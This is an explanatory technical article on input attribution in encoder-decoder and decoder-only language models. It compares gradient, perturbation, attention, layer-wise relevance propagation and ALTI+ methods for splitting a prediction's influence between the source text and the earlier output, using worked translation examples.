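# Source-side and target-side attribution in encoder-decoder and decoder-only language models

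## What does it mean to attribute an output to the source or to earlier output?

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word, a piece of a word or a punctuation mark. When it translates a sentence or summarises a document, each choice of token depends on the source, which is the text being translated or summarised, and on the target prefix, which is the output tokens before the one being chosen. Attribution methods score how much each of these input tokens influenced each output token. A researcher can use the scores to ask whether a Dutch word in a translation was influenced more by the English sentence or by the Dutch words before it. Researchers have also used them to look for hallucination, meaning fluent output that the source does not support.

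Write $x$ for the source and $y_1, \dots, y_T$ for the output tokens. The probability that the model assigns to the whole output is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

A model of this kind is autoregressive, meaning that each token it picks becomes part of the input for the next pick. The source stays the same at every step, while the prefix starts empty and grows by one token per step. The formula is the chain rule of probability, so it holds even for a model that ignores $x$ and writes the same Dutch sentence every time. It shows what a prediction can depend on, but how much the prediction depends on each part has to be measured, which is the purpose of attribution.

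### Where the source and the prefix enter

An encoder-decoder model takes in the source and the earlier output separately. The encoder turns each source token into a vector, a list of numbers that represents the token in its context. The decoder then generates the output. Both use attention, which gives each available position a weight, with the weights adding up to one, and outputs the weighted sum of the vectors at those positions. *Network Edge Inference for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that encoder tokens can draw on context to their left and right, while the decoder combines self-attention over the output so far with cross-attention over the encoder's vectors.

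A decoder-only model has no encoder and no cross-attention. Source and prefix form one sequence, and each position can draw only on itself and the positions before it. *Recurrent Reasoning on Symbolic Puzzles with Sequence Models* (2026) compares the two designs on a puzzle task, where the source is the current state of the puzzle plus the goal and the output is the next state. Its encoder-decoder model, T5-small, encodes state and goal together, then conditions each output token on the resulting vectors and the output tokens before it. Its decoder-only model, GPT-2, receives state, goal and next state as one flat sequence. The same product formula applies to both, but GPT-2 has no built-in boundary between source and output, so an analyst has to mark it. In *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024) write the formula for decoder-only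 models without $x$, since the source is an early part of the token sequence.

Decoder-only designs now dominate, but *From Tokens To Agents* (2026) still credits encoder-decoders with an advantage on tasks where input and output are clearly separate. New encoder-decoders also keep appearing. Google DeepMind released T5Gemma 2 in December 2025. Alastruey, Bafna and colleagues built one family of decoder-only models and one encoder-decoder for Meta's translation system, which covers more than 1,600 languages (*Omnilingual MT*, March 2026).

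These newer models also differ in how the source and the prefix reach the decoder. *T5Gemma 2* (Zhang, Suganthan and colleagues, 2025) merges the decoder's self-attention and cross-attention into a single operation, so one set of attention weights is divided between source and prefix positions, much as in a decoder-only model. The source still passes through its own encoder first. Meta's encoder-decoder started from a system that passed the whole source sentence to the decoder as one pooled vector, and Alastruey and colleagues added attention to individual source tokens at a later training stage. Before that stage, there were no cross-attention weights that could be used to attribute output to separate source words.

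### One row of scores or a whole matrix

Ferrando and colleagues describe input attribution as estimating how much each input element contributes to a model's prediction. A classifier that labels a film review positive or negative makes one prediction, so attribution gives one row of scores, one per token of the review. A generator makes a new prediction at every step, so its scores form a matrix. In *Inseq*, a paper on a Python library for attributing generated text, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) write each entry as $A_{ij}$, the importance of input $i$ for output token $j$.

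If the rows are inputs and the columns are output steps, the source part of this matrix is a full rectangle. The target part is a triangle, because an output token can influence only the tokens after it. If each word is one token, a five-word source and a five-word translation give 25 source scores and 10 target scores.

The columns can differ greatly. *Democratizing Advanced Attribution Analyses of Generative Language Models with the Inseq Toolkit* (Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues, 2024) gives an example in which a decoder-only model continues the prompt "To innovate one should" with "think outside the box". When the model predicts "think", the word "innovate" has a score of 0.7 and the prediction has a probability of 0.5. When it predicts "box", the score of "innovate" has dropped to 0.15, most of the attribution falls on the earlier words of the idiom, and the probability is 0.99. This makes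 sense, since a reader could also complete "think outside the" without seeing the prompt. Averaging the scores into a single row for the whole output would hide this shift.

### Four ways to get a score

An attribution score explains some quantity, usually the probability of the chosen token or its logit, the raw score that the model later converts into a probability. Contrastive attribution instead explains the difference in score between the chosen token and a stated alternative. Here $f_w$ is whichever quantity the analyst picks, and $w$ is the output token.

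Gradient methods measure how much $f_w$ would change if the vector for an input token changed very slightly. The gradient has one number for each dimension of that vector, and its length can serve as the token's score. Gradient × input multiplies the gradient by the vector itself to estimate importance rather than sensitivity. Both methods can understate a token's importance where the function is flat. If either of two words is enough to determine the prediction, a small change to one may barely affect it, so the gradient can be close to zero even though the word mattered. Integrated gradients reduce this problem by moving the input in small steps from a neutral baseline to the real text and accumulating the gradients along the way.

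Perturbation methods change the input and measure the effect on the output. The procedure usually called *leave-one-out* deletes token $i$, runs the model again, and uses the drop $f_w(x) - f_w(x_{-i})$ as the token's score, where $x$ is the whole input, including the prefix. The score is easy to interpret but slow to compute, since each deletion requires another run. *AttriBoT* (2024) consists of shortcuts for approximating it. Deleting a word also leaves a sentence unlike normal text, so part of the drop may come from the damage to the sentence rather than the missing word. A word can also score zero because another word carries the same information. Methods such as SHAP and LIME use many altered versions of the input, which takes more computation.

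Attention weights are the easiest attribution scores to obtain, because the model computes them anyway. However, Ferrando and colleagues describe a general view that they are unfaithful explanations, meaning that they do not reflect what drove the prediction. One reason is that each weight multiplies a vector, so a large weight on a tiny vector contributes little. The weights are also hard to compare between source and prefix. In the standard encoder-decoder, cross-attention weights add up to one over the source and self-attention weights separately add up to one over the decoder's own positions, so a cross-attention weight of 0.3 and a self-attention weight of 0.3 are shares of different totals.

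The output of an attention operation is a sum of transformed vectors, one for each position it draws on. Decomposition methods score each position by the length of its vector, or by how close that vector is to the total. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023) includes a basic and an extended version of the length-based score among its baselines, and the extended version also accounts for the parts of the layer around attention. Each score describes only one layer, so tracing an output back to the input tokens requires combining scores across all layers. Ferrando and colleagues note criticism that attention rollout, the common way to do this, relies on simplistic assumptions.

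No family of attribution methods is clearly best, and the ranking seems to depend on the test. Ferrando and colleagues say that decomposition methods perform well compared with gradient and perturbation methods on a set of classification benchmarks, whereas *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* (2022) cites earlier comparisons in which gradient methods performed better.

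### From vectors to words

Many of these methods return more numbers than anyone can read. In an example from the Inseq documentation, a model translates "Hello world, here's the Inseq library!" into French. With 13 source tokens, 12 output tokens and 512 dimensions in each source vector, a gradient method yields nearly 80,000 numbers for this one sentence. By default, Inseq aggregates them by taking the L2 norm over the 512 dimensions (the square root of the sum of their squares), which leaves 156 scores, one for each pair of a source token and an output token. It then rescales the scores for each output token so that they add up to one, counting source and target scores together. *On Identifiability in Transformers* (2019) similarly divides each token's gradient norm by the sum over all tokens.

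The L2 norm is never negative, so an input that made the output token more likely can get the same score as one that made it less likely. Adding up the products in gradient × input, instead of taking their norm, would keep the sign.

The next step is to combine token scores into word scores. Sarti and colleagues give the example of "Explanation", which a model may split into "Expl" and "anation". The analyst can add the scores of the pieces, average them or keep the largest, but adding favours words that happen to break into many pieces. Taking the norm of each vector before adding them prevents opposite values from cancelling. For long outputs such as summaries, the analyst can combine word scores into sentence scores in the same way.

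### "The teacher loses her job"

In one example from Sarti and colleagues, the source and the prefix influence a prediction in different directions. M2M-100, a multilingual encoder-decoder translation model, translated the English sentence "The teacher loses her job" into Dutch as "De leraar verliest zijn baan", which means "The (male) teacher loses his job". The gradient × input scores are below, with source words in the upper rows, prefix words in the lower rows, and the probability of each output word at the bottom.

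| Input word | Side | De | leraar | verliest | zijn | baan |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | source | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| teacher | source | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.06 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| loses | source | 0.11 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| her | source | 0.15 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| job | source | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.24 |
| De | prefix | | 0.23 | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
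| leraar | prefix | | | 0.17 | 0.13 | 0.03 |
| verliest | prefix | | | | 0.18 | 0.08 |
| zijn | prefix | | | | | 0.26 |
| **Probability** | | 0.69 | 0.28 | 0.35 | 0.65 | 0.29 |

The error is in the *zijn* column, where "her" has become "his". The upper half of the table shows scores of 0.21 for "her", 0.10 for "job" and 0.03 for "teacher". Alone, these scores would suggest that the model used the right word but still made the error for no visible reason, and that "teacher" had almost no influence.

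The lower half gives a reason. *Leraar*, the masculine noun for a teacher, scores 0.13, more than four times as much as the English word it translates. Nothing in the English sentence indicates that the teacher is a man, but the model had already written the masculine noun two words earlier, and *zijn* matches it. A source-only table would omit this influence because *leraar* is not in the source. Sarti and colleagues suggest that a strong prior bias towards masculine forms, visible in both the noun and the pronoun, may have caused the mistake.

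*Verliest* ("loses") scores even higher than *leraar*, at 0.18, but this probably means less. The word immediately before the predicted one has the highest target-side score in every column that has a prefix, and Dutch verbs carry no gender information. *Leraar*'s score is high for a word two places back. The other words at that distance score 0.05 (*De*, for *verliest*) and 0.08 (*verliest*, for *baan*).

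These differences are rather small and come from a single sentence. If the scores are L2 norms, Inseq's default, they have no sign, so the 0.21 for "her" could reflect a push towards "his" or away from it. To test whether the gender of the noun mattered, Sarti and colleagues then swapped *leraar* for a gender-neutral word.

The scores in each column also add up to less than one, at 0.57 for *De*, 0.81 for *zijn* and 0.86 for *baan*, probably because the table leaves out some of the model's input tokens. According to Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation*, M2M-100 takes a language code at the start of both the source and the target, plus an end marker after the source. Inseq's *Attributing Multilingual MT Models* also treats the language codes as part of the model's input. Under the default settings, these tokens would receive part of each column's total. This would fit with the gap being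 widest for *De*, at 0.43, where there are no earlier Dutch words to receive a share. If so, the missing 0.19 in the *zijn* column could belong to either side, and the source's share of that column could be anything from 0.44 to 0.63. The table can therefore be used to compare words within a column, but not to determine what fraction of the prediction belongs to the source.

### When the source side is enough

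Some tasks need only the source scores in the upper half of the table. One is word alignment, which pairs each word of a translation with the word it translates. Sarti and colleagues give it as a reason to attribute the source separately. Taking the highest source score in each column above matches *leraar* with "teacher", *verliest* with "loses", *zijn* with "her" and *baan* with "job". These four pairs are correct, even though *zijn* is a mistranslation of "her". The fifth word, *De*, is wrongly matched with "her". Word alignment doesn't need the prefix scores, because the goal is to find which source word corresponds to each output word, regardless of what else helped to produce it.

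Source scores are also enough for the first word of an output, because there is no earlier output to attribute it to. Sarti and colleagues studied this case in translations from Turkish, whose pronoun *o* can mean "he", "she" or "it". They had a model translate sentences of the form "O bir ..." ("He/She is a ...") into English for 49 occupations, and it produced "she" in only five of them. The English pronoun comes first, so its gender must come from the Turkish words or from the model's own tendencies. The importance of the occupation word rose with the gender imbalance of that occupation in US labour statistics, with rank correlations of 0.25 for plain gradients and 0.22 for gradient × input. Integrated gradients gave 0.09, which was not statistically significant. The sentences and the model were the same throughout, so whether the study found an effect depended only on the attribution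 method.

Once there is a prefix, the model needs both the source and the prefix to generate any word that must agree with earlier output, such as a pronoun with its noun, or an adjective with the gender of a word already generated. It also needs both to end a sentence. Sarti and colleagues gave Flan-T5 the question "Does 3 + 3 equal 6?", and it output "yes" and stopped. In their attribution matrix, stopping relied on the "yes" in the prefix. The question is the same before and after the answer, so the source alone cannot explain why the model stopped at the second step and not at the first.

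### Training data and citations

Two other lines of research are also called attribution. Training data attribution looks for the examples in a model's training set that shaped a given prediction. If M2M-100 writes *leraar* because most teachers in its training text were men, no entry in the table above can show this, since the table covers only the source and the earlier output. Finding those training examples takes different methods, some of which simulate training.

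Document citation is easier to confuse with this kind of attribution, because the cited documents are often part of the input. Checking a citation means asking whether the passage supports the claim, whereas an attribution score measures whether the passage influenced the model. *AttriBoT* includes a baseline that compares the meaning of a response with that of each supplied passage, without using the model that wrote the response. This baseline can therefore give a high score to a passage that played no part in producing the response.

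Attribution scores can still help produce citations, but within limits, as Sarti and colleagues show in a 2024 paper. They gave a small language model a question together with passages from Wikipedia. Where the answer referred to the passages, the scores picked out the two that held the relevant information. The model also added a remark about the population of the Hawaiian islands, which was influenced by the names of other islands. The passages had so little influence on the answer to the question itself that the researchers suspected it came from memory. When they asked again without the passages, the model still answered correctly.

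## How is the split measured in an encoder-decoder model?

Cross-attention weights can't measure the split between source and target prefix, even though a standard decoder receives the source only through cross-attention. The weights over the source always sum to one, even when the model finishes an idiom that it could have finished from the prefix alone.

The prefix takes a different route through the layer. At each step, self-attention first combines the vectors of the prefix into one vector, $\tilde{y}^s$. The cross-attention block then adds the source:

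$$\tilde{y} = \mathrm{LN}\Big(\sum_j F(e_j) + b + \tilde{y}^s\Big)$$

Here $e_j$ is the encoder's final vector at source position $j$, and $F(e_j)$ is that vector after the model has multiplied it by its attention weight and some learned matrices. The bias $b$ is a constant, and LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the vector. The last term is the residual connection, a copy of the block's input that carries information from the prefix and is not multiplied by any cross-attention weight. If the source vectors are much shorter than the residual vector, the output comes almost entirely from the prefix, whatever the attention weights are.

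Residual connections can carry much of a position's own information from one layer to the next. *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models* (2021) compares how much each position takes in from other positions with how much it keeps of itself. In masked language models, which learn to fill in missing words, the share from other positions was well below half. Those models have no cross-attention, so the figure is only a rough guide to what to expect in a decoder.

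The weights are also hard to interpret on the source side because they apply to encoder states, and each state contains information from other words in the sentence. A weight of 0.6 on the third state therefore can't be read as a weight of 0.6 on the third word.

The model still needs its own cross-attention weights. *Evaluating Explainable AI Attribution Methods in Neural Machine Translation* (2026) describes experiments that feed attribution scores into the attention of translation models. Replacing the cross-attention weights with these scores often caused large drops in translation quality, though some of the same scores helped in the encoder's self-attention. However, a drop in quality doesn't measure what fraction of a prediction came from the source.

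Ma, Li and Koehn made an early attempt to measure the source's influence more directly. They trained a translation model with an extra decoder that had no access to the encoder's output, and measured how far the two decoders' predictions diverged. Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2020), in *Analyzing the Source and Target Contributions to Predictions in Neural Machine Translation*, object that similar predictions wouldn't show that the main decoder ignored the source, because the extra decoder might have learned to reach the same answer another way. They instead examine the internals of the decoder that makes the prediction.

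### Layer-wise relevance propagation

Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, introduced the basic technique for image classifiers. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the model's output score and passes it backwards, one layer at a time, until it reaches the inputs. Each number in a layer receives some of the score, called its relevance, and the total stays the same throughout:

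$$f = \sum_i R_i^{(L)} = \dots = \sum_i R_i^{(2)} = \sum_i R_i^{(1)}$$

Under the conservation principle, the relevance of all input tokens adds up to $f$. In the version by Voita and colleagues, $f$ is the logit of the token that the model ranks highest, and an input token's relevance is the sum of the relevance of each number in its vector. The total relevance of the source tokens, divided by $f$, is therefore the fraction of the prediction attributed to the source. Most other attribution methods give scores with no such total.

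Conserving relevance requires a rule for dividing it at each step. Suppose a number $j$ in one layer is a weighted sum of numbers $i$ in the layer below, and $z_{ij}$ is the amount that $i$ adds to $j$. The simplest rule divides the relevance of $j$ in proportion to these amounts. You, Zeng and colleagues (2025) note in *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* that this rule gives exactly the leave-one-out scores in a purely linear model. The rule becomes unstable when positive and negative amounts nearly cancel, because it then divides by a number close to zero.

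The alpha-beta rule avoids this by handling positive and negative amounts separately:

$$R_{i \leftarrow j} = R_j \left( \alpha \, \frac{z_{ij}^+}{z_j^+} + \beta \, \frac{z_{ij}^-}{z_j^-} \right), \qquad \alpha + \beta = 1$$

The superscripts mark the positive and negative parts, and $z_j^+$ and $z_j^-$ are their totals. For example, if $j$ has a relevance of 1 and receives 3, 1 and −2 from three inputs, the proportional rule gives them 1.5, 0.5 and −1. With $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$, they get 0.75, 0.25 and 0. With $\alpha = \beta = 0.5$, they get 0.375, 0.125 and 0.5, so the negative input gets the largest score.

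Voita and colleagues tried setting both $\alpha$ and $\beta$ to one half, but the resulting patterns didn't look reasonable to them, so they chose $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$. Every score is then zero or positive, so the scores can be read as shares, without hard-to-interpret results such as a source share of 150%. The drawback is that the calculation ignores evidence against the predicted token at every layer.

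Some operations in a transformer are not weighted sums of this kind, including the softmax that produces the attention weights. For these, Voita and colleagues use a linear approximation:

$$z_{ij} = \frac{1}{n} f(0) + \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i} \, x_i$$

In this formula, $f$ is the operation and $n$ is the number of its inputs. Each input gets its gradient times its value, plus an equal share of what the operation would output if all inputs were zero. A softmax with all-zero inputs still outputs equal weights, so its inputs get shares of an output that none of them caused. You et al. count this as a source of error in LRP for transformers, since an input near zero still gets a share even though removing it would change almost nothing.

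### Passing relevance from the decoder to the encoder

LRP assumes a single stack of layers, but in an encoder-decoder every decoder layer also takes in the encoder's final states. Voita and colleagues therefore pass relevance back in two stages. They first pass it down through the decoder, and at each layer some of it goes through cross-attention to the encoder's final states. They then pass the relevance collected there down through the encoder to the source tokens.

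Suppose a decoder has two layers and a total relevance of 1. If the upper layer sends 0.4 to the encoder, 0.6 continues to the lower layer. If the lower layer then sends 0.2 to the encoder, 0.4 reaches the prefix tokens. The source share is the total the encoder received, 0.4 + 0.2 = 0.6. The relevance within the decoder shrinks from layer to layer, but the total across the encoder and decoder remains 1.

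Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) can't start on the encoder until every decoder layer has passed back its share of the relevance. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) generalises LRP to arbitrary architectures and handles this ordering in much the same way. The algorithm moves backwards through the model's computation graph, and an operation normally passes relevance on only after all its incoming relevance has arrived.

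At output step $t$, the two sides are then:

$$R_t(\text{source}) = \sum_i R_t(x_i), \qquad R_t(\text{target}) = \sum_{j=1}^{t-1} R_t(y_j)$$

$$R_t(\text{source}) + R_t(\text{target}) = 1$$

The target sum starts at $y_1$, the first real output token. When the model predicts $y_1$, the sum is empty, so the source share is 1 by definition, even for a model that always opens with the same word. Voita and colleagues therefore start their plots at the second token.

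They also report averages over 1,000 sentence pairs rather than scores for single sentences. All pairs in a set have the same source length and the same target length, for instance 20 and 23 tokens. They say reliable comparisons need fixed lengths. That seems right, because the second output token has one earlier token to draw on and the twentieth has nineteen. If lengths varied, a change in the average share could come from a change in the mix of sentence lengths.

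### What conservation leaves open

Bach and colleagues say that conservation, the requirement that scores add up correctly, does not by itself guarantee a unique or meaningful explanation. They construct a rule that satisfies conservation but gives every input the same sign as the prediction, which they say is unrealistic for many classification problems. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ also gives every input the same sign as the prediction, and Voita and colleagues accept this because they want proportions.

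You et al. show how much the scores can depend on details that don't affect the output. They use the function $x_1 x_2 x_3$ with inputs 2, 3 and 4, which gives 24. The rule they test splits the relevance of a product equally between its two factors. If the network computes $(x_1 x_2)x_3$, the inputs receive 6, 6 and 12. If it computes $x_1(x_2 x_3)$, they receive 12, 6 and 6.

Both sets add up to 24. But if $x_1$ came from the source and the other two inputs from the prefix, the source share would be 25% in one network and 50% in the other, even though both compute the same function. Setting any one input to zero removes the whole output, so leave-one-out gives each input a score of 24. Those scores don't depend on the order of multiplication, but they add up to 72, so they can't be used as shares of 24.

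The equal-split rule comes from AttnLRP, a later variant of LRP, so the example doesn't directly refute Voita and colleagues' numbers. It still matters for attention in general, because attention relies on multiplication. In cross-attention, the model multiplies queries from the decoder by keys from the encoder to get the attention weights, then multiplies those weights by values from the encoder.

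Another variant, CP-LRP, treats the attention weights as constants and sends all the relevance through the values to the encoder. AttnLRP sends half to the values and half to the weights, and the weights' half is then split equally between queries and keys. If the softmax passed on all the relevance it received, a quarter of the relevance entering cross-attention would return to the decoder through the queries. With 0.4 entering, the encoder would then receive 0.3 under AttnLRP and 0.4 under CP-LRP.

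I don't think we can settle which is right by arithmetic, because the prefix helps determine which source word the decoder draws on, and one could count that selection as influence of either the prefix or the source. Voita and colleagues also pass relevance through the softmax, so presumably some of it returns to the decoder in their version too.

The alpha-beta rule also loses relevance when a bias term is positive, because the bias takes a share that no token receives. Arras, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models*, point out that under LRP the token scores add up to exactly the logit only if all biases are zero. They left the version by Voita and colleagues out of their comparison because it doesn't conserve relevance inside attention layers and earlier work had found it numerically unstable.

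Relevance can also be lost when position is ignored. Many transformers add a position vector to each token's vector. In *Revisiting LRP*, Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) prove that conservation fails in such models when the analyst disregards the relevance of the position vectors. Dividing by the remaining total makes the scores add up to one again, but the source share will still be off if position accounts for a larger proportion of the relevance on one side than on the other.

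### Splitting vectors with ALTI+

*Towards Opening the Black Box of Neural Machine Translation* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2022) presents ALTI+, a method that estimates how much each input contributes to each attention block and then combines the estimates across layers. It extends ALTI, which *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* introduced for encoder-only models.

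The first step is to run the model and hold fixed its attention weights and the scaling factor in layer normalisation. The output of a block is then exactly a sum of vectors, one for each input, plus a bias. In self-attention, the inputs are the positions of the sequence, and each position's residual counts towards its own vector. In cross-attention, each encoder state has a vector, and the residual has a separate one. This decomposition puts the source and the prefix on the same scale, which attention weights do not.

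ALTI+ then scores each vector by how close it is to the sum. Let $T_j$ be the vector from input $j$. Its Manhattan distance from the output $\tilde{y}$ is the sum of the absolute differences in each dimension:

$$d_j = \lVert \tilde{y} - T_j \rVert_1, \qquad c_j = \frac{\max(0, \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - d_j)}{\sum_k \max(0, \lVert \tilde{y} \rVert_1 - d_k)}$$

A vector identical to the output vector has a distance of zero and gets the highest possible score. A vector whose distance is greater than the length of the output vector scores zero. Dividing each score by the total makes the contributions to each block add up to one.

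Earlier methods used the length of each vector, which is simpler, but a long vector can point away from the output. Suppose that two vectors, (4, 0) and (−1, 1), add up to (3, 1). Measured by Euclidean length, the second vector would get 26% of the credit. ALTI+ gives it zero, because its Manhattan distance from the output is 4, the same as the output's own Manhattan length. Zero is defensible for the first dimension, where the second vector lowered the output, but less so for the second dimension, where it supplied the whole value.

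*Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer* gives another reason to use Manhattan distance. A few dimensions in these models have extremely large values, and Euclidean distance squares them, so they dominate the result.

The paper tests the choice of measure on text classifiers by deleting the highest-scoring words and measuring how far the predicted probability falls. For BERT on short film reviews, the average fall was 0.134 with vector length, 0.30 with Euclidean distance and 0.317 with Manhattan distance, compared with 0.223 for integrated gradients. Switching from length to distance made much more difference than the kind of distance used. These classifiers take a single input text, so the results support the way ALTI scores a block but don't directly test a split between source and prefix.

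### One decoder layer worked through

Suppose a model has two source words and two prefix tokens as input. In the cross-attention block, the first encoder state contributes 0.5, the second 0.1 and the residual 0.4. None of these three is an input token, so ALTI+ has to trace each one back to the source words and prefix tokens.

The residual is the output of the self-attention block. If the first prefix token contributed 0.25 to that block and the second contributed 0.75, the residual's 0.4 divides into 0.10 and 0.30. On the source side, ALTI+ multiplies the contributions from all encoder layers, which gives a row of shares for each final encoder state. In this example, the first state is 0.8 from the first source word and 0.2 from the second, and the second state is 0.3 from the first word and 0.7 from the second.

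| Route | Source word 1 | Source word 2 | Prefix token 1 | Prefix token 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First encoder state (0.5) | 0.40 | 0.10 | | |
| Second encoder state (0.1) | 0.03 | 0.07 | | |
| Residual (0.4) | | | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| **Total** | 0.43 | 0.17 | 0.10 | 0.30 |

The source share of this layer is 0.60. If we look only at the encoder states, the first source position appears five times as important as the second. Once we account for mixing in the encoder, the first word is only about two and a half times as important as the second.

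A second decoder layer complicates things, because its inputs on the prefix side are no longer plain tokens. They are the outputs of the first layer, and those already contain information from the source. ALTI+ therefore adds two amounts for each source word. One comes directly through the second layer's cross-attention, and the other comes through the prefix positions, which absorbed it one layer earlier. (The prefix tokens themselves stay fixed throughout. How the source affected the choice of those tokens is a separate matter.)

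Suppose the second layer in this example has the same contributions as the first, and the first layer's result at the earlier prefix position was 0.3 from each source word and 0.4 from the first prefix token. The first source word then contributes 0.43 directly, 0.10 × 0.3 = 0.03 through the earlier position and 0.30 × 0.43 ≈ 0.13 through the current one, for a total of about 0.59. The second source word contributes about 0.25, and the two prefix tokens contribute 0.07 and 0.09.

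The source share has risen from 0.60 to 0.84, although the source share in each layer alone is 0.60. When the residual contributes the same amount at every position, the final prefix share is the product of the residual contributions of all layers, here 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16. After six such layers, it would be about 0.004. For the prefix share to be 0.30 after six layers, the residual would have to contribute about 0.82 in each layer.

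This makes the final split quite sensitive to how ALTI+ scores the residual. If the residual contributes 0.80 per layer, the prefix share after six layers is 26%, but if it contributes 0.85, the share is 38%. A small consistent error in the distance-based score could move the split by more than ten percentage points.

It still improves on attention rollout, an older method that multiplies attention matrices through the layers. Rollout assigns the residual half of each layer without measuring it. Applying that assumption to cross-attention in a decoder of fixed depth would give the prefix the same total share for every word of every translation.

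The two methods also treat the start of the output differently. In the model that Ferrando and colleagues describe, the decoder begins with a special marker, which ALTI+ counts as part of the prefix. The source share can therefore be below 1 at the first step, whereas Voita and colleagues define it as 1 there. In a multilingual model, the language code also receives some of the attribution. A researcher comparing the two methods has to align these conventions first.

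ALTI+ leaves out the feed-forward part of each layer. This omission looks fairly harmless in an encoder, since the feed-forward part doesn't move information between positions. *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* nevertheless proposes a score that covers the whole encoder block, including the feed-forward part. The case for including it seems stronger in a decoder, where a single position holds information from both the source and the prefix, and the feed-forward part could strengthen one and weaken the other. ALTI+ also stops at the last decoder state, so it doesn't explain why the model chose one word over another.

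### Evidence for ALTI+

Ferrando and colleagues applied ALTI+ to a six-layer German-English model they trained and to M2M-100, the multilingual model from the Dutch example above. They first measured how much of each final encoder state came from the source word at the same position. The average was 41% in the bilingual model and just over 47% in M2M-100, even though M2M-100 has twice as many encoder layers. On average, then, more than half of an encoder state comes from other words in the sentence, which is a good reason not to read a cross-attention weight as a weight on one word.

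The evidence that this mixing occurs is stronger than the evidence for its size. *On Identifiability in Transformers* used gradients on an encoder-only model and estimated that the word at the same position contributes around 10%. It also found that the original word could be recovered from the final state 93% of the time. Since the models and methods both differ, it's hard to know how much of the gap between 10% and 41% is real.

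Ferrando and colleagues next compared the contributions with human word alignments for 508 German-English sentence pairs. They used the fifth of the model's six decoder layers because earlier work had found that the second-to-last layer tends to learn alignment. Alignment error rate measures disagreement with the human annotations, so lower is better. Over five training runs, it averaged 47.7 for raw attention weights and 38.8 for ALTI+.

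The improvement over attention weights is clear. But a simpler method that uses vector lengths scored 41.4, and both methods' scores varied by well over a point between training runs, so the advantage over that method is modest. A good alignment also doesn't prove that the attribution scores are faithful to the model, as Ferrando and colleagues acknowledge. The bigger limitation for our purposes is that word alignment ignores the prefix, so the test checks the division within the source but not the division between source and prefix.

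### Attention to the end-of-sentence marker

Raw attention weights align badly because much of the weight falls on the marker at the end of the source sentence, which has no particular counterpart in the translation. ALTI+ gives this marker almost no contribution.

The value vectors, which attention multiplies by its weights, seem to explain this. They are close to zero at the end-of-sentence marker and the final punctuation mark. Cross-attention weights must sum to one, even when predicting the next word requires nothing from the source. The model can then skip the source by putting most of the weight on the marker, because its near-zero value vector leaves the residual almost unchanged.

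Earlier work had found that attention to these final tokens rises when the next token depends heavily on the prefix, as with particles or the last piece of a split word. Ferrando and colleagues found that the attention weight on the end-of-sentence marker correlated strongly with the contribution of the residual in almost every layer, and most strongly in the later ones.

They take this to show that the model uses the marker to avoid taking in source information. I would be a little more cautious. If the marker's vector is close to zero, moving weight onto it must shrink the source's contribution and raise the residual's, so we should expect a strong correlation from the arithmetic. The correlation confirms that the mechanism works, but it isn't independent evidence that ALTI+ measures the size of the prefix's contribution correctly. Using LRP, Voita and colleagues found instead that the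 end-of-sentence marker contributed more to the translation than any other source token.

An attention map can show a high total weight on the source even when the source share is low. This is especially likely when the weight is on the final tokens.

### Turning gradient scores into shares

Gradient methods don't need special treatment for cross-attention, because a gradient covers every path from an input token to the output. You still have to make several choices to turn the gradients into a source share.

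To measure the source's share, the analyst adds up the source scores and divides by the total for all inputs, including start markers and language codes. No score can be negative, and each must measure an input's contribution to the same quantity at the same output step.

The choice of norm can change which side gets the majority, even for the same model. If ten source tokens each have a gradient of length 1 and one prefix token has a gradient of length 5, adding the lengths gives the source 10 out of 15, or 67%. Adding the squared lengths gives it 10 out of 35, or 29%.

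Arras and colleagues use either the sum of absolute values or the squared length because both are additive, meaning that the score of a word or sentence is the sum of the scores of its parts. Plain length, Inseq's default, is not additive. An additive score would be the more sensible choice for comparing two groups of tokens, although the two additive options can still disagree.

Gradient × input can give negative scores, so one side's share of the total can exceed 100%. If the products add up to 3 on the source side and −2 on the prefix side, the total is 1 and the source share is 300%. If each side has only one token, taking absolute values first gives 60%. If a side has several tokens with opposite signs, the result also depends on whether the analyst takes absolute values before or after adding them. Integrated gradients have the same problem, and they also require a baseline for both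 the source and the prefix. Arras and colleagues observe that researchers usually have no ground truth for tuning such a choice.

A gradient share is a share of sensitivity, and Arras and colleagues note that gradients don't explain the score itself. LRP is meant to divide the score, and ALTI+ is meant to divide the final decoder state. A source share of 0.6 therefore means something different under each of the three methods, even for the same model and sentence.

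### What normalising throws away

None of these methods preserves the sign of a token's contribution. LRP with $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0$ drops negative contributions at each layer, ALTI+ works with distances and sets the lowest scores to zero, and a gradient norm has no sign. With any of them, "her" in the Dutch example could have added to the source share even if it made "his" less likely, so a high source share for a wrong word could mean that the source lowered that word's probability.

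Dividing by the total also hides the absolute size of each score. Suppose the source scores 6 and the prefix 2 at one step, and both score 6 at the next. The source share falls from 75% to 50%, although the source's own score hasn't changed. A reader who saw only the shares could easily conclude that the model had started to rely less on the source.

The relevance total is sometimes not worth keeping. Adding 10 to every logit can raise the total from 2 to 12 without changing any of the probabilities, so a higher total doesn't necessarily mean a more confident prediction. To check whether the source's influence itself has weakened, a researcher can report the unnormalised scores beside the shares, or delete part of the source while keeping the prefix fixed and measure how much the next word's probability changes.

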